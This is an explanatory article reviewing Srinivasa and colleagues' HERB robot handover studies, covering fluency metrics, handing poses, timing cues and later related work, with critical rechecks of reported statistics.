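# Siddhartha Srinivasa's research on fluent robot-to-human handovers

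## What a handover requires and how its fluency is measured

In a handover, a giver passes an object to a receiver directly from hand to hand. The most studied case in robotics is a robot that fetches something, such as a drink or a tool, and gives it to a person. People pass each other cups and credit cards all day and can seldom recall how they did it, but for a robot, someone has to specify how it holds the object, where it stops, when it stretches out its arm and what makes it open its hand.

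The roboticist Siddhartha Srinivasa and several colleagues worked on those specifications between 2010 and 2014. Srinivasa was then at Intel Labs Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University, and has been a professor at the University of Washington since 2017. Maya Cakmak, then at the Georgia Institute of Technology, was first author of the early robot studies. Min Kyung Lee, Jodi Forlizzi and Sara Kiesler were at Carnegie Mellon's Human-Computer Interaction Institute. Kyle Strabala and Anca Dragan, also at Carnegie Mellon, studied how people pass objects to each other, and Henny Admoni later worked with Dragan and Srinivasa on how a robot should let go of an object.

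All the robot experiments used HERB, the Home Exploring Robot Butler, which Intel Labs Pittsburgh developed to help around the house. HERB has two seven-joint arms and three-fingered hands, and it drives itself on a wheeled Segway base. Software can set the stiffness of the arms anywhere from locked to so slack that the motors only cancel gravity. During a handover, HERB keeps its arm slack and lets go when a pull moves the hand, which is the only way it can detect that someone wants the object.

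### Three phases, three agreements

In *Using Spatial and Temporal Contrast for Fluent Robot-Human Hand-overs* (2011), Cakmak, Srinivasa and colleagues divided HERB's part in a handover into approach, signal and release. The robot first drives towards the receiver with its arm in a carrying pose and stops at a set position. It then moves the arm to a handing pose, in which it offers the object. It waits until it senses a pull, then opens its hand and withdraws the arm. The team kept the arm's speed constant, so a designer using this scheme varies a handover by choosing the two poses.

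*Toward Seamless Human–Robot Handovers* (Strabala, Lee and colleagues, 2013) describes much the same sequence for both people and robots, calling the stages approach, reach and transfer. It adds that as the giver and receiver move, they must also agree on what to hand over, when, and where.

"What" includes whether a handover will take place at all, which one party has to propose and the other accept. "When" is the moment at which both are ready. "Where" is the handover configuration. For a robot giver, this means its grasp, arm posture and distance from the receiver at the moment of transfer, which together determine the object's position and orientation. People often settle all this without speaking, relying on context, on what each believes the other already knows, and on small cues such as a glance or a turn of the body. An outstretched arm brings the object closer and also shows that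 the giver is ready.

People do not always settle the "what", "when" and "where" of a handover in the same order. Strabala and colleagues worked through four everyday cases, two of which differ greatly. In one, a patient asks a care-giver for a glass of water and the care-giver agrees, which settles the "what" before anyone moves. The care-giver brings the glass, and the patient looks up at the care-giver and then at the glass. This settles the "when", because both now know that the handover can begin, although neither has reached out yet. They settle the "where" as their hands approach each other, guided by past experience (the care-giver may know that this patient cannot reach far) and by the need to keep the glass upright.

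Someone handing out concert flyers on a busy pavement has no history or prior agreement with the people passing by. The giver faces a stranger, steps forward and holds out a flyer, which fixes the "where" before the stranger has consented. The handover happens only if the stranger reaches for the flyer, and that movement settles both the "what" and the "when".

A robot that always followed the care-giver's sequence would therefore fail on the pavement. A robot needs a way to settle all three questions in whatever order the situation allows. However, the scheme is more a description of how handovers go than a tested theory. Strabala and colleagues built it by observing pairs of people in the laboratory in the United States, and their experiments with HERB each tested one part of it.

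### Two waiting times

When giver and receiver get the timing right, neither has to wait for the other. Cakmak and colleagues made this their definition of fluency: a fluent handover keeps both the robot's wait and the person's wait as short as possible. They computed the two from three moments:

- receiver's wait = time of transfer − time of first touch
- robot's wait = time of transfer − time at which the robot was ready

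Video of the receiver's hand showed when it touched the object. The robot's log recorded when HERB began waiting for a pull and when the person took the object.

Suppose the receiver touches a bottle at 8.0 seconds, the robot is ready to let go at 10.0 seconds, and the bottle changes hands at 10.5 seconds. The person has waited 2.5 seconds and the robot 0.5. If the robot is instead ready at 8.0 seconds and the person touches the bottle at 10.0, with the transfer still at 10.5, the two waits are reversed. The difference between the waits is always the time between touch and readiness, so it shows who was early and by how much. Neither wait reaches zero, because the person still has to pull and the robot still has to detect the pull.

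The receiver's wait, as measured, leaves out some of what people ordinarily call waiting. Someone who puts down their work, watches the robot for five seconds and then reaches out at exactly the right moment has a measured wait of almost zero, although they spent five seconds waiting for the robot. Cakmak and colleagues partly addressed this by also counting from the moment the hand began to move. The statistical results were the same, but neither measure counts time spent only watching.

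Other researchers have measured fluency more broadly. Hoffman's *Evaluating Fluency* (2019) sets out four objective measures for people and robots working side by side: the person's idle time, the robot's idle time, the share of time both are active, and the delay between one partner finishing and the other starting. *Object Handovers* (2020), a review by Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues, proposes a minimum set of measures that every handover experiment should report: the success rate, the total handover time, the time the receiver needs to complete the task the object was for, and a questionnaire on fluency, trust and the sense of working towards shared goals. The review lists waiting times among the measures in use but leaves them out of the minimum set, which it limits to measures that are clearly defined and easy to take.

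The two invented handovers above take the same total time, but a different party waits in each. A researcher who recorded only the total could not tell an impatient receiver from a hesitant one. A questionnaire may show that something felt wrong but not which party was early.

An experiment by Tian, Xu and colleagues (2025) suggests that people can find handovers more fluent even when they take longer in total. In *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant*, they had a mobile robot bring materials to 20 people who were building and painting birdhouses, and compared the sessions with earlier ones in which a hidden human operator had steered the robot. Handover episodes took longer on average under the operator's control, but the robot paused for less time at the participant's desk, and participants rated those sessions as more fluent (3.89 against 3.53). The comparison is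 loose, because the autonomous robot also made more mistakes and a pause at the desk is not the same as a receiver's wait.

Some recent work still measures waiting time, but it is no longer the usual measure. *See You Later, Alligator* (2025), a study of small talk between a robot and its human workmate, reports idle time for both as an exploratory measure. *R2HandoverSim* (Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark for robots that give objects to people, scores each attempt on five pass-or-fail criteria and records how long the robot takes to plan and move. It does not measure the receiver's waiting time because its simulated receiver is a motionless hand, which can neither grab too early nor hesitate.

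Timing can matter a great deal to a handover, even when a study doesn't report waiting time. In *When Will You Hand It Over?*, Khoshnazar, Degany and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to receive a parcel from a simulated giver. They call the result fluent, but they score whether the parcel passes across safely, without a drop, a hard knock or too much slipping. In one training run, the robot succeeded in 95% of attempts. When the researchers made the same giver start one second later, the success rate fell to 6%. In a second run, it fell from 87% to 34%.

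### Handing out drinks in public

Srinivasa's group became interested in timing after watching HERB time its handovers badly. At the Research at Intel day in 2010, the robot offered bottled drinks to visitors all day. It took a bottle from a table, turned 90 degrees towards where a demonstrator was gathering people, and said "Please take the drink". Then it waited for someone to pull on the bottle. If no one did within ten seconds, it turned another 90 degrees and dropped the bottle into a bin.

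This action was simpler than the approach, signal and release described above. The arm made no separate offering movement, so the spoken sentence had to signal the offer. The team had also told the visitors beforehand that HERB was playing a bartender and that, if they asked for a drink, they should pull it when the robot presented it.

Two cameras recorded the day. Cakmak and colleagues excluded the attempts in which something broke down or no visitor was nearby, and sorted the other 147 by how they ended.

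| How the attempt ended | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Nobody took the drink within ten seconds | 28 |
| The experienced demonstrator took it | 90 |
| A novice reached for it too early | 15 |
| A novice took it after the demonstrator's prompting | 7 |
| A novice took it unaided and at the right time | 7 |

Novices thus account for 29 of the attempts, and about a quarter of those went as intended. HERB's true success rate with strangers could be lower or higher. Some of the 28 time-outs were surely failures with novices too, and if all of them were, the rate drops to 7 in 57, or 12%. But some visitors may not have wanted a drink, and it is unknown how the 90 cases where the demonstrator stepped in would have ended otherwise. The team reported no waiting times for the day and had no second version of the robot to compare with. The demonstration could still show how handovers go wrong, and the recordings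 pointed to two faults.

One problem was that the robot's pose did not look like an offer. Several visitors who knew they were about to get a drink stood in front of the outstretched bottle and did nothing. A few may have missed the spoken sentence because they were talking to someone. But even when they turned back to the robot, they did not realize it was offering them the bottle, and often took it only after the demonstrator had pointed to it and told them they could. Under the 2013 scheme, the briefing should have established the "what", but for these visitors it had not. As a result, the robot could be left waiting for the full ten seconds.

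The other fault affected the visitors who were paying the closest attention. HERB carried the bottle in the same position in which it would offer it, so as the robot turned and the bottle came nearer, nothing visible marked the end of carrying and the start of offering. People grabbed the bottle while the robot was still turning, or before it had spoken, and the hand did not open. The problem was the "when" of the handover, and this time the person had to wait. Cakmak and colleagues thought the lack of a visible boundary was the main cause of these early attempts. That is a reasonable interpretation of the video, but the demonstration could not test it.

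Fixing one problem could easily make the other worse. A pose that looks more like an offer should help the visitors who stood and did nothing, but if the robot also carries the object in that pose, attentive visitors have even more reason to grab it early. The team therefore studied the problems separately. They first ran an online survey on which robot poses people see as handing something over, then an experiment on how sharply the handing pose should differ from the carrying pose before it.

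## Choosing how to present the object

### Poses that look like giving

For the online survey, Cakmak and colleagues made 15 pictures of a simulated HERB holding a drink. For each picture, 50 people chose one of five descriptions of what the robot was doing: holding or carrying the drink, handing it over, looking at it, showing it to someone, or something else. The pictures showed only the robot and the drink, so people could not infer the answer from a table or bystander.

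The poses differed in three features. Each feature had a neutral setting, one the team expected to suggest giving, and one they expected to work against it.

- **Arm extension:** the drink was about 50 cm from the robot, 80 cm away with the arm fully extended, or 20 cm away.
- **Hand position:** the hand held the bottle from the side, from behind (leaving the receiver's side free), or from the front.
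- **Tilt:** the bottle stood upright, leaned 45 degrees towards a receiver, or leaned 45 degrees back towards the robot.

Strabala and colleagues found that "handing over" was the most common answer for only the four pictures with a fully extended arm, where its share was 92%, 81%, 40% and 37%. In the clearest pose, at 92%, the hand was also behind the bottle and the bottle tilted towards the receiver. The chi-square statistic, which is higher when a feature and an answer are more closely associated, was 155.60 for arm extension, 100.51 for hand position and 46.41 for tilt.

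Arm extension clearly mattered, but the design makes the three scores hard to separate. The team combined favourable settings only with other favourable or neutral ones, so no picture showed an extended arm with the hand blocking the bottle. The hand was behind the bottle in two of the four extended-arm pictures but only two of the other eleven, so some of the effect attributed to one feature may come from the other. An extended arm also did not guarantee a clear message, since the share still ranged from 37% to 92% among the four pictures that had one.

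### Planning a configuration or learning one

A pose that looks like giving can still be awkward to take from. *Human Preferences for Robot-Human Hand-over Configurations*, a second paper from 2011 by Cakmak, Srinivasa and colleagues, compared two ways of choosing the whole handover configuration.

One was a planner that used a jointed computer model of a person, 162 cm tall. It worked in three steps:

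1. For each position and orientation of the object, count the ways in which the model person could take it without moving their feet. A "way" is a grasp together with an arm posture. Keep the object pose with the highest count.
2. For that object pose, choose the robot's grasp and its distance from the person so that the robot's arm has as many possible postures as it can.
3. Of those postures, choose the one furthest from the limits of the robot's joints.

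The first step counts comfortable and contorted ways of taking the object equally. The planner therefore favours poses that leave the receiver many options, which may not include the one the receiver would like best.

The other method learned from examples. Users set up configurations that they considered good or bad, and the robot scored each new candidate by comparing it with them:

score = mean similarity to the good examples ÷ mean similarity to the bad examples

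Similarity ranges from 0 to 1 and is the average of three scores. The scores for the object's pose and the robot's distance fall steadily as the candidate moves away from the example. The grasp score is 1 if the two grasps are the same and 0 if they differ.

In an invented case with one good and one bad example, a candidate scores 0.9 for object pose, 0.8 for distance and 1 for grasp against the good example, an average of 0.90. Against the bad example it scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0, an average of 0.37. Its overall score is about 2.5. Changing only the grasp, to one found in neither example, lowers the score to about 1.5. The score would drop just as far if the new grasp were a centimetre from the good one, because the method gives no credit for a nearly identical grasp.

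It is unclear which method produced the learned poses that people later tried. In their 2013 article on the same experiment, Strabala and colleagues write that the team took the median of the good examples for each parameter. That method ignores the bad examples and could combine values that no user had put together. The good examples were similar to one another, so the two methods may have produced similar poses, but neither paper compares them.

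### What people chose on a screen

Ten people supplied the examples. They stood in front of HERB and saw the five real objects: a plate, a notebook, a bottle, a shaker and a mug. They then used sliders to position a simulated HERB and submitted four good and four bad configurations for each object (the 2013 article says five of each).

The good examples clustered around similar positions and orientations, which Cakmak and colleagues took as a sign that people share an idea of a good handover. Many good examples kept the object in its default orientation, the one in which people usually see it. The plate lay flat in 85% of its good examples and 20% of its bad ones. The difference was smaller for the notebook, which was in its default orientation in 50% of its good examples and 40% of its bad ones.

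People judged reach less reliably. The model person could take the plate in 93% of its good examples, but the notebook in only 53% and the shaker in 40%. A taller person might have reached the object in some of the other examples.

The same ten people then chose the configuration they preferred in each of 61 pairs of pictures. The paper reports a chi-square for each preference, this time measuring how far the choices depart from an even split.

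| Preferred option | Choices | Share | Printed chi-square | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default orientation over another | 190 | 84% | 730.00 | 88.9 |
| Extended arm over a less extended one | 40 | 92% | 25.12 | 28.9 |
| High over low | 50 | 86% | 25.92 | 25.92 |
| Near over far | 50 | 74% | 11.52 | 11.52 |

The printed value of 730 is impossible, because the statistic cannot exceed 190 for 190 choices. The choices split 160 to 30, compared with an expected 95 to 95, so the correct value is about 89. Using 25 as the expected count on each side gives 730, but that count is correct only for 50 choices. The same error explains the printed value for the extended arm. After correction, both preferences are still far stronger than chance would produce, provided that the choices can be treated as independent.

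The choices were not independent, because each person made many of them. Someone who likes plates flat will choose the flat plate every time, so 19 answers from one person tell us less than single answers from 19 people. Still, the totals limit how much a few people with strong preferences could have affected the results. The default orientation was chosen 160 times out of 190, so at least seven of the ten people must have chosen it more often than not. For the extended arm, the minimum is nine people. For near over far it is only six, so that preference is the least secure of the four.

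Another reason for caution about the extended arm is that the team defined arm extension and several other posture properties to capture preferences in these data, then tested them on the same data. Extension has independent support from the 15-pose survey, but the other properties, such as whether a human arm could adopt a similar posture, do not.

The preference for near over far may also depend on the object. HERB's five objects included nothing sharp. Oechsner, Leusmann and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Perceived Danger on Proxemics in Human-Robot Object Handovers*, had a ceiling-mounted arm bring nine kitchen items towards 48 people, who adjusted its speed and stopping distance until they felt comfortable. An earlier survey had rated how dangerous each item seemed in a robot's grip, from 0 to 100. The preferred distance in centimetres followed a straight line:

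distance = 15.2 + 0.144 × danger rating

This gives about 16 cm for a sponge, rated 7.4, and 25 cm for a chef's knife, rated 70.8. People also wanted the more dangerous items to approach more slowly. They pressed a button on the robot instead of taking the item, so the distances measure how close they would let a knife come. The best distance for grasping its handle could be different.

### Ten people and a real robot

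People can judge from a picture whether a pose looks right, but they don't have to bend down to take the object. In the second study, ten other people stood on a marked square while HERB brought them each of the five objects twice, once in the planned configuration and once in the learned one, in random order. After each pair, they said which they preferred, which looked more natural, which was more appropriate and which was easier to take, giving 50 choices per question.

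People chose the learned configurations more often on all four questions, though not by much. They did so in 62% of choices on liking (p = .09), 64% on naturalness (p = .05), 62% on appropriateness (p = .09) and 54% on practicality (p = .57). The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if people had no real preference.

Only naturalness reached the usual threshold of .05, with 32 of 50 votes. With 31 votes, p would have been .09. These tests again treat each person's repeated answers as independent, but the 31 votes on liking could have come from a group in which only four of the ten people usually preferred the learned configuration. The direction of the result is plausible, but the trial is too small to establish it.

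Cakmak and colleagues also counted three signs of effort in the videos: bending, stepping forward and taking the object with a fully stretched arm. Planning did better on this measure, with 28 instances against 36 for the learned configurations.

| Object | People who preferred the learned pose (of 10) | People who found it easier to take (of 10) | Signs of effort, planned | Signs of effort, learned |
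|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 7 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Mug | 8 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Notebook | 4 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Plate | 6 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Shaker | 6 | 6 | 13 | 19 |

The planner did not account for the fact that people hold mugs upright. It offered the mug upside down with the handle towards the person, because the model person could grasp it comfortably that way. Some participants twisted their hand as they took it so they could turn it the right way up. Eight of the ten preferred the learned configuration, and six remarked that its handle was in the right place. For the mug, the configuration people preferred also took less effort to reach.

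For the notebook, six people preferred the planned configuration, and one said she did not have to stretch her hand out as much. The learned configuration caused seven signs of effort, and the planned one caused two. This fits the examples from the first study, in which reach was often poor and the default orientation hardly distinguished good examples from bad ones. People may care less about a notebook's orientation because nothing can fall out of it.

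The overall advantage of planning in reach comes largely from the shaker, which accounts for six of the eight extra events. Without the shaker, the totals are 15 and 17. Yet some participants said the shaker's two configurations were almost the same.

The planner was also at a disadvantage because its model person was 162 cm tall, while the participants averaged 175.5 cm. One participant, who was 192 cm tall, bent down for every delivery, accounting for ten of the 32 bends in the trial. A planner given the receiver's height might have required less effort from the participants.

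### Fitting the pose to the person

Height is easy to correct. In *Intent-Handover*, Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues (2025) used a camera to locate the receiver's shoulders, elbows and wrists, and placed the object where a seated person could take it with the elbow bent at about 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the reach in that posture is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the upper arm and forearm. Someone with a 30 cm upper arm and a 25 cm forearm would get the object about 39 cm in front of a reference point on the torso.

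Two people with equally long arms may still find different postures comfortable, especially if one has a stiff shoulder. Bestick, Pandya and colleagues, in *Learning Human Ergonomic Preferences for Handovers*, a group that included Anca Dragan, had a robot estimate this from the way a person takes things. They gave every arm posture a cost:

cost = sum over the joints of weight × (joint angle − neutral angle)²

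The neutral angles describe the person's most comfortable posture, and the weights show how much they mind moving each joint away from it. In the model, people usually, but not always, choose the more comfortable posture. If one available grip has a discomfort score of 1 and the other has a score of 2, the model predicts that the person will choose the first grip 73% of the time. The robot starts with many guesses about the angles and weights. After each handover, it raises the probability of the guesses that made the person's choice likely.

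The robot can present the object in the way it currently estimates is most comfortable for the person, or in a way that will teach it more about the person's preferences. In simulations, the robot learned faster with the second strategy but made the simulated person less comfortable while learning. In a trial with five people, the second strategy predicted their choices better at first, but the comfort-first strategy soon caught up. Four of the five preferred the comfort-first strategy.

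That preference is hard to interpret because the comfort-first version handed over only a bicycle lock, the other version handed over only handlebars, and everyone tried the comfort-first version second. The robot also could not measure arm postures accurately, so the researchers told it which grip each person had taken. The trial supports the idea that a robot can learn from such choices, but it provides little evidence of how much more comfortable handovers become. Ardón, Cabrera and colleagues, including Cakmak, extended the problem to receivers with limited arm mobility. Their method adapts the object's pose to what a person's arm can do and to the task ahead, and they compared it with other methods in an online study of 259 people.

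Personal differences may also complicate the first HERB study's finding that ten people's good examples looked very alike. *Studying How Object Handoff Orientations Relate to Subject Preferences on Handover* (2023) describes a much larger collection of handovers between people, with 204 objects and 96 pairs drawn from 32 participants. After each handover, the giver and receiver both rated their comfort and said whether they agreed on the location. The receiver then demonstrated how they would have preferred to receive the object. This design can show when a giver and receiver have different ideas of a good handover, a difference that pooling everyone's examples would average away.

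### Fitting the pose to the task

The default orientation is a rough guide to what someone will do with an object. People do not always turn an object for the receiver. In 30% of the handovers of a newspaper, book, cup or pot that Strabala and colleagues observed between people, the giver turned the object to make it easier to take.

A robot can present an object better if it knows the task. In *LLM-Handover*, Tulbure, Zurbrügg and colleagues (2025) used a language model to infer which part of an object the person would need to hold, based on a description of the object and its intended use. The robot then grasped a different part. The tasks included using a screwdriver to drive a screw and using one to play a xylophone, and no single orientation is right for both. Participants preferred this method in 86% of cases.

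In the *Intent-Handover* study, Zhang and colleagues separately tested the effects of leaving free the part of the object a person needs and keeping the gripper clear of their hand. Thirty people tried the full system and three versions with one or both considerations switched off. Leaving the needed part free raised trust, keeping the gripper clear raised perceived safety, and comfort was highest when the robot did both.

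In their 2026 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues tested four methods in simulation and then with 30 people. The method with the second-highest success rate in simulation, 66%, touched the simulated hand least often but received the lowest ratings for comfort and safety. They attributed the low ratings to grasps that covered the part the receiver wanted. These results appear to show that geometry is a poor guide to comfort, but people may have been reacting to failed handovers as much as to awkward ones. The same method also failed most often on the real robot, where its success rate fell to 57%, and all four methods rank in the same order for comfort as for real-world success.

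The most direct measure of a useful pose is whether the receiver can start work without adjusting their grip. In *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection*, Scheidemann, Tulbure and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to create images of different ways to hold an object for a given task. Their robot chose the image that best matched the receiver's hand and turned the object accordingly. Twelve people each received five objects by this method and five by an older one that used fixed rules to present the part to hold. They could use the object immediately in 16 of 60 handovers with the new method, compared with 6 of 60 with the older one. Large adjustments fell from 21 to 11.

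Ten of the twelve participants thought the new method understood the task better, and eight preferred it overall, but 44 of its 60 handovers needed an adjustment or failed. One participant complained about a mug that arrived upside down, with its handle within easy reach. The system had no rule for keeping objects upright, so it could repeat the mistake HERB's planner made in 2011.

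## Signalling when to take the object

A pose that everyone recognises as an offer can still leave the receiver unsure when to take the object. After the missed offers and early grabs at the 2010 demonstration, Cakmak and colleagues proposed designing the robot's poses around two kinds of contrast. *Spatial contrast* is how much the handing pose differs from the poses the robot would use for other actions with the object, such as showing it to someone. *Temporal contrast* is how much the handing pose differs from the carrying pose just before it. A robot that drives up with its arm already stretched out has high spatial contrast but almost no temporal contrast.

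The team expected spatial contrast to shorten the robot's wait, because people would recognise the offer sooner. They expected temporal contrast to shorten the person's wait, because a clear change of pose would show when the robot was ready.

### Four ways to deliver a bottle

To test both ideas, HERB delivered bottles in four ways, using poses based on the 15-picture survey.

| Contrast | Carrying pose | Handing pose | People who grabbed early (of 24) |
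|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial and temporal | Bottle close to the robot, hand in front of it | Arm fully extended, hand behind the bottle | 0 |
| Spatial only | Handing pose, pulled back 10 cm | Arm fully extended, hand behind the bottle | 9 |
| Temporal only | Bottle close to the robot, hand in front of it | Arm partly extended, hand at the side of the bottle | 0 |
| Neither | Handing pose, pulled back 10 cm | Arm partly extended, hand at the side of the bottle | 3 |

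Each of the 24 participants sat on a tall chair in front of a computer screen. HERB always offered the bottle at the same spot to their right, so it drove closer when its arm was only partly extended. Half the participants watched the robot approach. The other half did an attention test in which a character appeared every 1.2 to 1.4 seconds, and they had to press the space bar unless it was an X. They used their right hand for both the key and the bottle, so a failed grab could make them miss key presses.

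Everyone practised first, and HERB said "Please take the object" when it was ready. During the experiment it stayed silent, and participants had to take the bottle as soon as they thought they could. Each person received eight bottles, two in each condition. The team analysed only the last four, to exclude the effects of unfamiliarity.

Temporal contrast shortened the person's wait, with F(1,22) = 9.05. (F compares the difference between conditions with the scatter in the data, and chance alone would produce a value near 1.) The paper prints a p-value below .005, but this F gives about .006, which is still good evidence. Temporal contrast had no significant effect on the robot's wait, and spatial contrast had no significant effect on either wait (F = 0.97 for the robot and 1.16 for the person).

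Early grabs explain the lost time. When HERB carried the bottle on an extended arm, six of the people watching the robot grabbed the bottle while HERB was still driving and held on until they got it. Three busy participants reached for the bottle, gave up, went back to the screen and tried again once the robot had stopped. After failing once, some people waited longer than they needed to, so an early grab could lengthen the robot's wait as well as the person's.

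Cakmak and colleagues suggest that spatial contrast may do harm when temporal contrast is missing, since nine people grabbed the object early when HERB's arm was extended and only three did when it was partly extended. The evidence for that difference is weak. The same 24 people tried both conditions, and the paper does not report how many of the three were also among the nine, so an exact test could give anything from p = .03 (if all three were) to p = .15 (if none were). There is much stronger evidence for the drop from nine early grabs to none when HERB added temporal contrast to the extended arm (p = .004).

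The reason temporal contrast worked is less clear. The carrying pose that created the contrast also kept the bottle close to the robot and behind its hand, so people may have waited because they understood the arm's movement as a signal or because they couldn't get at the bottle sooner. At least one participant seemed to use the movement, timing her reach so that her hand arrived as the robot's arm stopped. To separate the explanations, a robot would have to carry the bottle within reach but in a pose that clearly wasn't an offer. Either way, the advice for designers is to keep the object close and covered until the robot is ready to let go.

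Busy participants missed an average of 2.54 characters with temporal contrast and 3.05 without it. The 2013 article by Strabala and colleagues prints the second figure as 3.50, which nearly doubles the difference. The original difference is about half a character among 12 people, and the team reports no significance test for it. Busy participants also spent less time holding a bottle that HERB had not yet released (F = 14.55), because they often waited for the robot to stop completely before reaching. Four of them took more than half their bottles without turning their heads from the screen.

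Cakmak and colleagues suggested that spatial contrast showed no effect because participants didn't need to work out whether a pose was an offer. The participants knew that HERB would bring them a drink, had instructions to take it, and never saw the robot do anything else. A fair test would need people who are not expecting a handover and a robot that sometimes carries the object past them, shows it to them or puts it down. The researchers could then count the offers people missed and the times they tried to take something the robot wasn't offering.

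### How the arm should move

HERB's arm moved at a constant speed, so the experiment could not show whether the movement itself helps people time their reach. In *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers*, Keenan and Dessing (2025) studied this in virtual reality, where participants used a hand-held grabber to take a peg from a robot arm.

In the first experiment, with 24 people, the robot either moved first or waited for the person to start. When the robot moved first, people began earlier, moved for less time and took a straighter path. They probably began earlier partly because they had something to respond to, but the straighter path suggests that they also used the robot's movement to predict where the peg would end up.

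A second group of 24 people, including four from the first, took part in two further experiments. The researchers excluded five who missed the peg in more than half their trials. When the robot slowed down smoothly before stopping, people brought the grabber closer to the peg before the final pick-up than when the robot moved at a constant speed or kept accelerating. When the robot turned the peg to its final angle only in the second half of the movement, people took longer to reach the peg and missed it more often.

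These results favour a robot that moves first, slows down before it stops and turns the object early. The results are exploratory, though, and the virtual peg was weightless and snapped to the grabber like a magnet. In the two later experiments, the robot held the peg out for only about half a second, so hesitation was a far greater disadvantage than it was with HERB.

### How people settle the moment

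Givers and receivers adjust to each other before either reaches out. In *Predictability or Adaptivity?* (2011), Lee, Forlizzi and colleagues watched five pairs of people and eight trained dogs with their handlers to look for ways a robot could do the same.

The dogs followed a fixed routine. They brought a dumbbell, glove, doll or ball, stood facing the handler and held on until the handler gave a command. The people took turns bringing ten household objects to a partner who was either reading a magazine or packing a box. They carried the object in both hands 66% of the time, although none of the objects was heavy. In all but six of 123 cases of two-handed carrying, Lee and colleagues saw the carrier drop one hand just before stopping and reach out with the other.

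The 2013 article interprets the two-handed grip as a signal that the giver is not yet ready to hand over the object, and cites HERB's contrast experiment as support. But Lee and colleagues had asked the givers to act as carers, and warned that this might have produced the careful grip. HERB carried its bottles in one hand, so its experiment cannot explain why people use two. Whatever the reason for the grip, the receiver can see the giver's pose change when one hand lets go, which is similar to HERB's temporal contrast.

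Givers typically began reaching before they had stopped walking, but not if the receiver was looking elsewhere. In 58% of trials, the giver came close and moved the object towards the receiver's hand. In 34%, the giver held it out from more than two arm's lengths away, and both people closed the gap. In 7%, the receiver held out an open hand without looking up, and the giver put the object into it.

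Lee and colleagues used these observations to propose two designs for a robot. The fixed design, based on the dogs, always carries the object in the same way and lets go after a spoken command and a grasp. The adaptive design, based on the people, reaches out while still moving, pauses if the receiver is busy and puts the object on a table if they are too busy to take it. The paper does not test either design on a robot. HERB's routine in the contrast experiment was closer to the fixed design, since the robot extended its arm at the same point in every delivery whether or not anyone was looking.

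### Predicting a reach

To find out which cues come before a reach, Strabala, Lee and colleagues filmed 27 pairs of people unpacking groceries and packing a picnic basket (*Learning the Communication of Intent Prior to Physical Collaboration*, 2012). The participants made 248 handovers without knowing that the study was about them. For every tenth of a second, a coder recorded where each person stood, which way they faced, what they were looking at and whether their hands were full.

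The team then trained a decision tree, a classifier that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. It compared the three seconds before a giver reached out with three-second stretches that led to something else, such as putting an object on the table for the other person to pick up. The questions concerned the order of events and ignored their duration, so a slow turn towards the partner counted the same as a quick one. The tree predicted a reach when it found four cues:

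- The giver's hand had not just received an object, and neither person had been passing things by setting them down.
- The giver was holding an object and was not facing away from the receiver.
- The giver turned from side-on to face the receiver, while the receiver looked towards the giver.
- The giver looked at the receiver, or at their own hands or the object in them.

The tree used neither mutual gaze nor distance, though the team had expected both to matter. The two people looked at each other before only 43% of reaches, compared with 11% of randomly chosen stretches of time. A reach is therefore more likely after mutual gaze, but a robot that waited for it would miss more than half of reaches. Mutual gaze alone would correctly classify about 66% of an even mixture of reaches and random stretches. It was enough for the receiver to look towards the giver, who might be looking at the object.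 Distance was a poor guide because people often reached out early. They were 1.5 to 2.75 metres apart in 37% of cases, and even further apart in almost 18%.

A cue that the decision tree leaves out can still matter to people, because a tree drops cues that add little to those it already has and cannot use cues that are equally common before reaches and at other times. Gaze remains useful in newer systems. In *RGB-D Video Generation for Improving Human-to-Robot Object Handover Prediction* (2026), a robot receiver with no information about gaze or the object mistook 95.5% of non-handover movements for handovers. Adding the person's gaze cut this to 31.8%, and adding both gaze and object cues cut it to 13.6%.

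The tree was right in 89% of cases in the data Strabala and colleagues used to choose the best classifier, but in only 82% of cases in the data they held back for the final test. In their 2013 article, they nevertheless claim that 89% of handovers can be predicted in advance. The 82% figure is fairer, because choosing the best of many classifiers favours one that happened to do well on the selection data.

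Even 82% accuracy could produce many false alarms in a real kitchen, where most moments do not lead to a reach. Suppose a robot checks 1,000 moments, 50 of which come just before a reach, and the tree is right 82% of the time for both kinds of moment. The robot would correctly flag 41 reaches but also raise 171 false alarms, so only about one alarm in five would be right.

### A procedure for a robot giver

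The 2013 article combines these findings with the HERB experiments in a procedure for a robot that brings someone an object:

1. Approach with the object in a distinctive carrying pose.
2. Near the person, check whether they are looking at the robot and whether their hands are free.
3. At a good moment to interrupt, reach out with the object towards the person's torso.
4. If the person reaches out first, respond by reaching towards them.
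5. If no good moment comes during the approach, stop near the person and reach out anyway.

Each step has some support, but the article does not test the procedure as a whole. The last step is the most doubtful. Strabala and colleagues (2012) advise that a robot reach only after the person glances towards it, and in Lee and colleagues' adaptive design the robot would put the object on a table. HERB's busy participants took bottles from an arm that was already waiting, but they had instructions to. Someone absorbed in their own work might ignore the arm or resent it.

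The same article reports a study in which HERB was the receiver and took the object in 83% of 70 attempts by five people.

### Learning when to act

Much of the later research on timing concerns robots that receive objects. In *Understanding Preferred Robot Reaction Times for Human-Robot Handovers* (2025), Leusmann, Felder and colleagues asked 20 people to hand bottles to a robot arm that started moving at five different times. Participants rated each start as too early, too late or about right, and a line fitted to their ratings gave an ideal start time of 3.38 seconds after the chime that told them to begin. This includes the time they took to pick up the bottle. The robot then needed another 4.62 seconds to complete its movement.

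Designers therefore cannot use the number to decide when a robot giver should reach. Leusmann and colleagues contrast it with an earlier finding of 0.43 to 0.63 seconds for people taking objects from robots. Their method is easier to apply to robot givers, because researchers could vary when the robot reaches and ask people the same question. They would still need to measure waiting separately, since fluency ratings did not differ significantly between the five timings.

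A robot also has to cope with people who don't start on time. Khoshnazar and colleagues' simulated receiver failed when its partner started a second late. They fixed much of the problem by adding random delays of up to one second during training, which raised success with unfamiliar simulated partners from 31% to about 80%. Robots that learn to give objects in simulation may likewise need to train with receivers who reach at varied times, although the team did not test this.

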